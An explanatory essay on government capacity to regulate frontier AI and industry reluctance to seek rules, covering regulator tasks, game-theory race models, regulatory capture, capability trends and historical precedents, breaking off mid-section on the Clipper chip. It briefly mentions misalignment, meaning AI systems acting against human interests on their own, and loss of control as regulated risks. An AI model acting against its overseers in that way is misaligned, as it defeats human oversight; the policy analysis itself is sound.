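# Whether governments are equipped to regulate frontier AI, and why technologists have been reluctant to ask for their help

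## What regulating frontier AI involves and who would do it

Frontier AI regulation is government oversight of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, analyze documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a handful of companies can build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026). China's developers include DeepSeek and Z.ai.

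Two disputes about government oversight of frontier AI are closely linked. One is whether governments have the institutional capacity for it, meaning the staff, money, information and legal authority. The other concerns AI developers, who for years mostly avoided asking for government oversight. But in May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for oversight, and the US government largely declined.

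### The five tasks of a regulator

A regulator of frontier AI has five tasks: learning what companies are doing, testing models, deciding what is allowed, enforcing decisions, and responding to incidents. A hypothetical case shows how they fit together. A company is halfway through training a model when its engineers notice that it has become very good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. A bank could use such a model to repair its systems, but a criminal gang could use it to shut down a hospital's.

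At this point nobody outside the company knows about the model, so the regulator has to find out that it exists, what the company's own tests found, and whether staff are already using it internally. Some of this may appear in the company's safety framework, which says which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The rest has to come from reports the law requires the company to file, from employees who come forward, or from a direct demand. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, made such demands on August 29, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so during training,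 when they are also hardest to assess, and a regulator that first hears of a model on launch day has missed that stage.

Then someone has to establish how dangerous the model is. Testers want a version without safeguards, because the public version's refusal to attack a hospital shows little about what the model could do for a user who got around its safeguards. CAISI reported in May 2026 that developers frequently supply such a version. Testers often measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. For example, they can ask two groups of novices to break into the same practice network, let only one group use the model, and compare how many succeed. The methods are still unsettled, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance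 for evaluating uplift. Recent models do better on many tasks the longer they compute before answering, so a cheap test can understate what a well-funded attacker would get out of the same model.

Suppose the novices with the model break in four times as often. Somebody still has to weigh the bank against the hospital and decide whether the company may release the model generally, release it only to vetted security firms, delay release until the safeguards improve, or not release it at all. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where strategists speak of a "firebreak", a visible boundary between conventional and nuclear arms that makes escalation harder. Kreps sees no such boundary in AI, and so no clear threshold that a regulator could apply.

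A regulator might allow a company to release a model to vetted security firms, and the company, with a competitor about to launch, might do the vetting carelessly. Enforcement means noticing this and making the company stop, through an order, a fine or a lawsuit. Unlike voluntary testing, it requires legal authority. A government laboratory can examine a model that a company hands over willingly, but it cannot fine anyone unless a statute lets it.

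Three months later, a gang gains access to the model through a front company, and an attack takes down a hospital network. The regulator has to find out about the attack, trace it to the model, get the developer to cut off the gang, warn other developers whose models have the same ability, and work out why the earlier test or the vetting failed. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the model could not be recalled because anyone could have kept a copy. Incidents can also happen before release, and NIST has issued guidance on preparing for them during training and evaluation.

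Governments seem least prepared to respond to incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization, but fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. An assessment based on public information could miss informal channels between companies and governments or credit arrangements that nobody uses.

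### Kinds of rule

Governments can put very different obligations on the company in this story. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and no regulator is responsible for enforcing. If the company promised to test for hacking ability and then skipped the tests, it would risk its reputation and perhaps its standing with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports one such commitment, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026.

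A disclosure law requires a company to tell the public or an agency certain things, such as what its safety framework contains or that a serious incident has occurred. The law can penalize the company for staying silent or making false statements, but the company still decides whether to release a model. It could accurately report the model's hacking ability and start selling the model the same day.

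Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model, or in stricter versions may not train it, until an authority gives permission. The company must show that the model is safe enough, and the authority needs staff who can judge what it submits. A ban prohibits a class of systems or a use outright. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, including exploiting people's vulnerabilities and scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

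Actual laws combine these types, and some add duties that don't fit neatly into any of them. The EU Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks, which goes beyond disclosure. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to have safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. It would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages when a company's carelessness caused such harm.

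Every binding rule also has to specify whom it binds, which has proved surprisingly hard. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability and sets no numerical threshold. That definition can stay current as the technology changes, but a company cannot easily tell from it whether a law applies to a model it has not finished training. SB 1047 set a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, and a later version added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from a different style of training and from computing for longer when it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

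The same paper considers the main alternative to regulating models, which is regulating their uses, and finds that it can burden development just as heavily because customers facing compliance costs adopt less AI. The paper favors regulating the company instead, with a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research. This approach copes better with changes in technique, but it would work less well for a small firm that reached a dangerous capability cheaply.

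### The public bodies

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes an office that makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for national security risks and serves as the industry's main point of contact in government. Of the five tasks, it mainly does the testing, and it does as much of the learning as companies permit.

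The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is likewise a research organization inside government without regulatory powers. It has belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government, since a reorganization in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). It gets models before their release under voluntary agreements with the major developers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how Britain arrived at this position. Successive governments preferred to regulate uses of AI through existing agencies, and the government that took office in 2024 promised to go further but had not done so by mid-2025.

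The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand information, examine models, require corrections and impose fines. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has had these powers since August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). They formally cover most of the five tasks.

Two American states have also passed frontier AI laws, both of which mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties.

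Legislatures give such bodies their powers, and the US Congress seldom passes a new statute for a new technology. Kreps attributes this partly to a lack of expertise, since only 7 percent of members in the Congress of 2017 to 2019 reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Kreps also points to what political scientists call fire-alarm oversight, in which members wait for the public, interest groups or the press to raise an alarm instead of looking for problems themselves. Kreps is fairly relaxed about this. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, a feature that told users' friends what they had bought on other sites, and a petition, lawsuits and departing advertisers ended it without any new law. But a technically minded user could find out what Beacon was doing, whereas in the imagined case nobody outside the company can see the hacking ability while training continues,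 so only an employee could raise the alarm.

### The technologists and what they ask for

"Technologists" covers three groups with different interests. Founders and executives decide what a company releases, sign its commitments and represent it to governments, and they answer to investors. Engineers and researchers build the models, usually know more about them than their employers publish, and can quit or report a violation. People who work on AI safety study how models could cause harm and how to prevent it, and they work in companies, universities, nonprofit groups and government institutes such as AISI. In the story above, engineers noticed the hacking ability, a safety researcher might have designed the test for it, and an executive decided whether to tell anyone. The groups overlap and people move between them. Anthropic's founders, for example, were OpenAI employees who left in 2021.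 Still, a survey of researchers or a chief executive's testimony is poor evidence of what the other groups think.

Asking government for help can mean asking for money or protection, such as subsidies, cheaper electricity for data centers or trade restrictions on a foreign rival, or it can mean asking for rules, such as mandatory testing of a company's own models. Technologists were never reluctant to ask for money or protection, so the reluctance discussed here is about asking for rules. Some requests fall in between. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI urged policymakers in 2026 to give CAISI more money and support. That would strengthen the testing of OpenAI's models without requiring OpenAI to submit them. CAISI itself has a protective role as well as a testing role, because NIST lists among the center's duties guarding American technology against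 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research address governments' capacity to regulate frontier AI and technologists' reluctance to ask for their help, and each supports different conclusions. Economic and political theory can predict when companies will police themselves and when regulators will start to serve the industry they oversee, but the predictions are only as good as the theory's assumptions are for AI. Historical cases show what scientists and engineers did when they faced a comparable choice, but there are few such cases, and people tend to remember the dramatic ones.

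Surveys and interviews record what technologists say they think, but the people who reply may not be representative. Testimony and lobbying records show what companies asked for in public, which may be a bargaining position. Outside groups that score companies on their promises can check what a company has published, but much less of what happens inside it.

Field experiments provide the best evidence on cause and effect, because researchers can assign inspections at random and compare the results, but they have not studied AI companies. Counts of staff, budgets and powers measure a regulator's resources, though a well-staffed agency can still perform badly. The most direct evidence comes from cases where governments tested a frontier model or intervened. These cases are few and recent, and officials keep many of the details secret.

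### Timeline

- July 2023: Leading US AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and sets up AISI. The US announces the institute that later becomes CAISI.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California.
- January 2025: Trump returns to office and at first signals a limited role for government in regulating technology.
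- September to December 2025: California and then New York enact their frontier AI laws.
- August 2, 2026: The EU AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six AI companies sign the voluntary accord.
- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and are due to take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

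## What theory predicts about self-regulation and about regulators

A company that builds a dangerous model has its own reasons to test it. A disaster would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and affect the executives themselves. Supporters of self-regulation are relying on these reasons being strong enough. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can help work out when they are.

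### Two companies and a fine

Suppose two companies are about to release competing models. Each must decide whether to test fully or cut testing short, without knowing what the other will do. If both test fully, each earns 6 units of profit. If only one cuts testing short, it launches first and earns 8, while the other earns 1. If both do, neither gets a head start, and accidents and lost trust reduce each company's profit to 3.

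| What a company earns | Competitor tests fully | Competitor cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| If it tests fully | 6 | 1 |
| If it cuts testing | 8 | 3 |

Cutting testing raises a company's payoff by 2 whatever its competitor does. Both companies therefore cut and earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the risks. A voluntary commitment to test changes nothing unless breaking it damages a company's reputation enough to reduce its payoff by more than 2.

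If a regulator has probability *p* of catching a company that cuts its tests, and fines it *F* when it does, cutting costs the company *p* × *F* on average. Cutting stops being worthwhile once *p* × *F* exceeds 2. If the regulator catches every offender, any fine above 2 is enough. If it catches one in four, the fine must exceed 8, which is everything the company earns by cutting while its competitor tests. If it catches one in twenty, the fine must exceed 40.

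In theory, then, a government could save money on inspectors by threatening enormous fines, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and legislatures cap fines, in some AI laws far below the cost of training a model. Once the fine reaches its limit, the regulator can deter more cheating only by catching more of it. That takes the institutional capacity to find out that a company skipped tests and then prove it. A regulator that hears of half the cases and can prove half of those catches a quarter of offenders. If it hires engineers who can prove nearly all the cases it hears of, it catches almost half, and the fine needed to deter cheating falls from 8 to a little over 4.

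Avoiding mistaken fines matters as much as detection. A regulator that understands the technology poorly will sometimes fine companies that tested properly. If it does so with probability *q*, companies that test honestly also face an expected fine, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > 2. With *p* at 25 percent and *q* at 15 percent, the fine has to exceed 20.

This assumes that the companies face the choice only once, which is doubtful, since they release models several times a year and watch each other closely. Suppose each company tests fully for as long as the other does, and stops for good once it catches the other cutting tests. A company that cuts then gains 2 now and loses 3 in every later round. If it values each round at 40 percent or more of the one before, it no longer gains by cutting, and the two can keep up full testing without a regulator. But this depends on each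 company being able to see what the other did. If a skipped test comes to light only one time in four, the threshold rises to about 73 percent, and companies that expect someone to win the race within a few years may not be that patient. A public body that only published accurate reports on who had tested what could therefore help keep testing going without fining anyone.

These payoffs are invented. If business customers insist on seeing test results, or courts make careless developers pay for the damage, cutting testing may cost a company more than it gains, and then there is no dilemma. Defenders of self-regulation think the real payoffs are closer to that. A foreign competitor makes the dilemma harder to solve, because if the fine applies to only one of the two companies, that company tests and earns 1 while the other cuts testing and earns 8.

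### A race in which everyone fears the disaster

Fearing their own technology may not make executives more careful. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams take risks even though a disaster is the worst outcome for every team, including the one that causes it.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill counts compared with corner-cutting,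 because when capabilities are widely spread, dropping precautions does little to improve a team's position.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a competitor's win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. It rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls when skill plays a larger role.

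Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
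| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, more information makes things worse. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are.

There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. At *μ* = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and about 0.5 percent with five.

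The information result complicates regulation, because a disclosure law that showed every company how far along the others were could speed up the race. A law could avoid this by requiring companies to report their capabilities to the regulator in confidence and publish only their safety practices. Most of the paper's remedies aim to reduce enmity between companies or the number of competitors, through building trust, sharing technology, joint projects and mergers. Several of these could conflict with competition law, so even companies that wanted to restrain themselves might need a government's permission.

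It is unclear how closely frontier AI resembles this race. In the model, there is a single finish line and the winner takes everything, whereas several AI companies have traded the lead so far and all of them have kept selling. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It shows that fear of disaster may not be enough to make competitors careful, but its percentages are not forecasts.

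### Whom the regulator serves

Both models support outside enforcement if the enforcer wants to prevent harm. Stigler disputed that assumption in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which is best known for the claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. Economists call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in the article.

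Stigler's argument starts from the benefits that only a government can give an industry. One is money, but a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share. Existing firms benefit more from keeping new ones out, so he predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in one new major carrier between its creation in 1938 and when Stigler wrote. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

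In Stigler's account, voters put up with regulation that favors an industry because each of them loses only a little. A voter has to judge a party on hundreds of issues at once and has no reason to study oil import quotas, which matter a great deal to an oil company. The losers fight back when they are few and organized. For example, veterinarians, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers, got protective licensing later in states where livestock was more important.

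The theory implies fairly clearly that frontier AI companies could use regulation to limit competition. The industry consists of a few rich companies, and Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying. A licensing system would give them the control over entry that the theory predicts they want. Even a rule sincerely meant to improve safety can shut out smaller companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's example of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many small banks to leave the business. But AI companies sell to banks, hospitals and software firms, which can organize as effectively as the livestock farmers did and would object to rules that raised prices without improving safety.

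Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics, took the argument further in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). The essay draws on public choice, a school of economics that treats politicians and officials as people pursuing their own interests. Tabarrok separates misuse, in which people do harm with AI, from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human interests on its own. For misuse, Tabarrok expects some sensible rules and many costly ones, because voters blame officials for accidents but not for inventions that never arrive, and because organized groups will ask for protection. Tabarrok expects governments to do worse on misalignment. Politicians gain little by preventing a global harm that might come long after the next election, and they have strong military and economic reasons to push the technology forward. Tabarrok argues that companies' bad incentives do not imply that governments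 have better ones.

That last point seems right, and people who call for regulation often skip it. The prediction about misalignment has been less accurate in Europe, where the EU AI Act's duties extend to loss of control. It is more accurate for the United States, where CAISI is expected to protect developers as well as test their models.

### How much capture there is, and how to limit it

Stigler's evidence was thin. More than half of the coefficients in his statistical tests on occupational licensing were not significant, and he acknowledged that the data were crude. Events soon went against his theory of industry control too. According to a ProMarket essay for his article's fiftieth anniversary, the United States abolished much of the regulation that had sheltered trucking companies and airlines from competition in the 1970s and early 1980s. It also passed consumer and environmental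 laws that the theory does not easily explain.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars diagnose capture far too readily. One of its examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' view. Generations of scholars quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested person expected it. Another example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which others had attributed to pressure from existing stations. The book's chapter on early radio found no sign of improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

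Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture from strong in the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Suppose a testing rule prevents harm worth 10 and costs 4. If lobbyists weaken it until it prevents harm worth only 7, the public is still 3 better off than with no rule, and the capture is weak. If it prevents harm worth only 3 and still costs 4, the capture is strong and repeal makes sense. Moss and Carpenter suspect strong capture is rare. They also think companies now more often try to weaken or remove rules, which they call corrosive capture, than to use rules against competitors.

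Two other ideas in the book bear closely on AI. One is cultural capture, in which officials absorb the industry's outlook and sincerely believe they are serving the public. This seems a real danger in a field where testers and developers share training, friends and former employers, and AI policy experts have raised it in interviews. The other is that when products are so complex that only the industry understands them, a regulator has to rely on the industry for information and will tend to make decisions that favor it. That may still be better for the public than banning the product or leaving it unregulated. Expertise inside government reduces this dependence, so building capacity also guards against capture. Moss and Carpenter list other safeguards, including court review, a range of independent experts, and officials whose job is to argue against the agency's favored view.

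Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite addressed deterrence and capture together in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed a pyramid of penalties, in which the regulator begins with persuasion, moves to warnings and then fines if the company does not cooperate, and at the top can take away its license. Most cases should end near the bottom, because both sides know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. To guard against capture, they would give public interest groups access to the regulator's information, let them take part in the bargaining, and allow them to sue if the regulator is too lenient.

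Graduated enforcement suits an industry of five or ten companies that deal with the same officials year after year, and it means a small agency doesn't have to take every late report to court. But it fits some AI risks badly. A warning is no use once a company has published a dangerous model's weights, so a regulator would have to start with much stronger measures for that kind of decision. Graduated enforcement also requires severe penalties as a last resort, which neither CAISI nor AISI can impose.

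### Acting too early or too late

Even an honest and well-staffed regulator has to decide when to act. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to look actively for signs that they were wrong, rather than to wait or try harder to predict. For frontier AI, this advice favors releasing a model in stages over publishing its weights. It also favors laws that legislators have to review after a few years.

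The pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it, makes the dilemma worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that trend held, task length would double about 6.7 times in the two years it might take to write a rule, which is roughly a hundredfold increase. An agency that started drafting when models could do a day's work would finish when they could do a hundred days' work. If the rule took six months, task length would only about triple.

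The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Growth over two years could still range from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The task lengths are much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

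The trend may not describe ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* recounts the ways in which METR itself says its tasks are easier than real ones. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models there manage much shorter tasks than the extrapolations imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

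Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure harm. A model that could do a year of bookkeeping unaided might endanger nobody, but one that could break into a hospital's network in an afternoon would be dangerous. Being able to work a hundred times longer would not make that second model a hundred times more dangerous. The damage depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards hold, and whether the hospital has repaired its systems, perhaps with the same model's help. A 50 percent success rate is useless to a hospital that needs its software to work every time, but a criminal can try again after a failure.

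The hundredfold figure is a better guide to which rules will be out of date in two years than to how much more dangerous models will be, which it predicts poorly. A rule that names a test score or an amount of computing may be out of date before it is fully drafted. A duty to test for dangerous abilities before release and report the results can last much longer, if the regulator can update the tests without starting a new rulemaking.

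### Rules aimed at companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer regulating companies to regulating models for the same reason. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and a legislator with no technical training can follow a spending figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, which works because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates much of banking through the institution, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

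Regulating the company rather than the model also avoids some problems of definition. A law that requires disclosure for each new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine their existing models. A covered company could instead report regularly on any major new ability it had found in anything it was building or using, and report again before any decision likely to add a great deal of capability. The regulator could also examine dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as weak protection of a secret algorithm or an employee who sabotages internal safety systems.

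A $1 billion threshold addresses part of Stigler's warning, because start-ups would bear none of the cost. It does less to prevent capture, because the agency would deal with a handful of very large companies, all with a strong interest in its decisions, and would depend on them for much of its information.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer might split its spending among several legal entities to stay under the limit. They reply that banking and labor law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that such a maneuver would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They worry more about the objection that dangerous abilities might become cheap enough for small firms, and say they have no very good answer to it. Strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between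 countries. If small firms could afford dangerous abilities, Ball and Ramakrishnan would most confidently support heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

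## Historical cases: what technologists learned from dealing with governments

Long before frontier AI existed, physicists, biologists, chip makers and programmers all had to decide how far to involve governments in a new technology. Some asked for money or laws, and others spent years fighting officials' demands. The oldest case began with scientists who thought the government was paying too little attention.

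### Physicists and the atomic bomb

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, tried to persuade researchers in several countries to stop publishing their findings on nuclear fission. The effort was voluntary, and it collapsed when one team, led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, published anyway.

Szilard then turned to the US government. He worked on a letter with Albert Einstein and the economist Alexander Sachs, who delivered it to President Roosevelt on October 11, 1939, according to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. In the letter, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Einstein warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. He suggested "permanent contact" between the administration and the physicists working on chain reactions. He also asked for help with uranium supplies and funding,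 but not for rules. Federal support began with $6,000 for materials. By 1945 the Army was running the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people.

After Hiroshima, the Truman administration wanted lasting control of atomic energy. The May–Johnson bill of October 1945 would have put all of it under a commission of civilian and military experts and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*), but many researchers in Chicago and at Oak Ridge thought it would keep the military in charge in peacetime.

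The opponents organized quickly. The four main laboratories agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, and they argued for civilian control, open research and international control of atomic weapons. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported at the time that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to Atomic Archive, five full-time civilian commissioners took over from the Army, with a military committee to advise them.

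The scientists did less well on secrecy. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress turned the bill's section on disseminating information into one on controlling it. Information about making nuclear weapons became secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes to set up a program restricting the spread of information, according to FAS's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Late changes also added heavy punishments for distributing nuclear secrets, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. In 1954 the civilian commission that the scientists had fought for took away Oppenheimer's security clearance.

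Most of these physicists wanted strong government control of atomic energy, but they fought over who would exercise it. They concluded that scientists had to be in Washington when Congress wrote the law, and they founded groups such as the Federation of American Scientists to stay there. Their situation was unusually favorable because Congress had no precedent to work from and few other people could explain the technology. Kreps treats the 1946 Act as a rare case in which Congress had to write a new law because no existing one fit.

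### Biologists write their own rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that step after Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object. Three years later Berg led a small committee that asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different sources. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to develop guidelines.

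About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They tried to match precautions to hazards, but they had stopped the experiments that would have measured those hazards. On the last evening, lawyers described the lawsuits the scientists might face, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The next day all but four or five voted for a provisional statement, and a day later an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

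The biologists thought they had reassured the public, but newspapers responded with doomsday stories, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later, according to TIME's *Doomsday*. One critic compared the scientists to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, on the same day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated banning the research at Harvard and MIT. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that a Cambridge study commission then recommended making the NIH guidelines a city ordinance, and the council agreed. It also reports that New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed after biologists, including Norton Zinder, lobbied him hard. Zinder had sat on the committee that called for the moratorium.

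Kennedy wanted a national commission like the one for atomic energy. He put off action in September 1977, and the legislation died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other. NIH began to relax its rules soon afterward, as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. Some researchers and investors had already made other plans because they worried about a patchwork of local rules. Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva.

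Participants and critics drew different lessons from Asilomar. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH a few months after the conference, thinks the scientists put their freedom at risk by volunteering restraint. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* reports that when an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right "in that time and place". An essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that the self-regulation Asilomar made into a model may secure scientists' authority more than it serves the public.

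The guidelines that followed Asilomar had force because NIH controlled research funding, although people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval, and NIH cut his funding. Companies that took no federal grants followed the guidelines voluntarily. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government agency has no comparable leverage over them unless it is a large customer.

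### Chip makers ask for money

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had taken most of the world market for memory chips. American chip makers asked the federal government for help, and in 1987 fourteen of them formed Sematech, a research consortium to improve manufacturing. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, which the members matched. Congress had relaxed antitrust law for joint research in 1984. American companies regained the lead in the early 1990s, and in 1994 Sematech's board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996.

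The industry concluded that a government could be a good partner. But Sematech was one of several causes of the recovery, along with a trade agreement with Japan, Korean competition in memory chips and Intel's move into microprocessors. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chip maker Cypress, complained that Sematech was a club for large companies, and several of its members left in the early 1990s. None of this involved rules restricting the chip makers' own products.

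### The fight over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s it was spreading from armies and banks to ordinary computers, and the FBI feared that wiretaps would stop working. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for secure telephones designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. NIST, the agency that now houses CAISI, and another federal body would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in.

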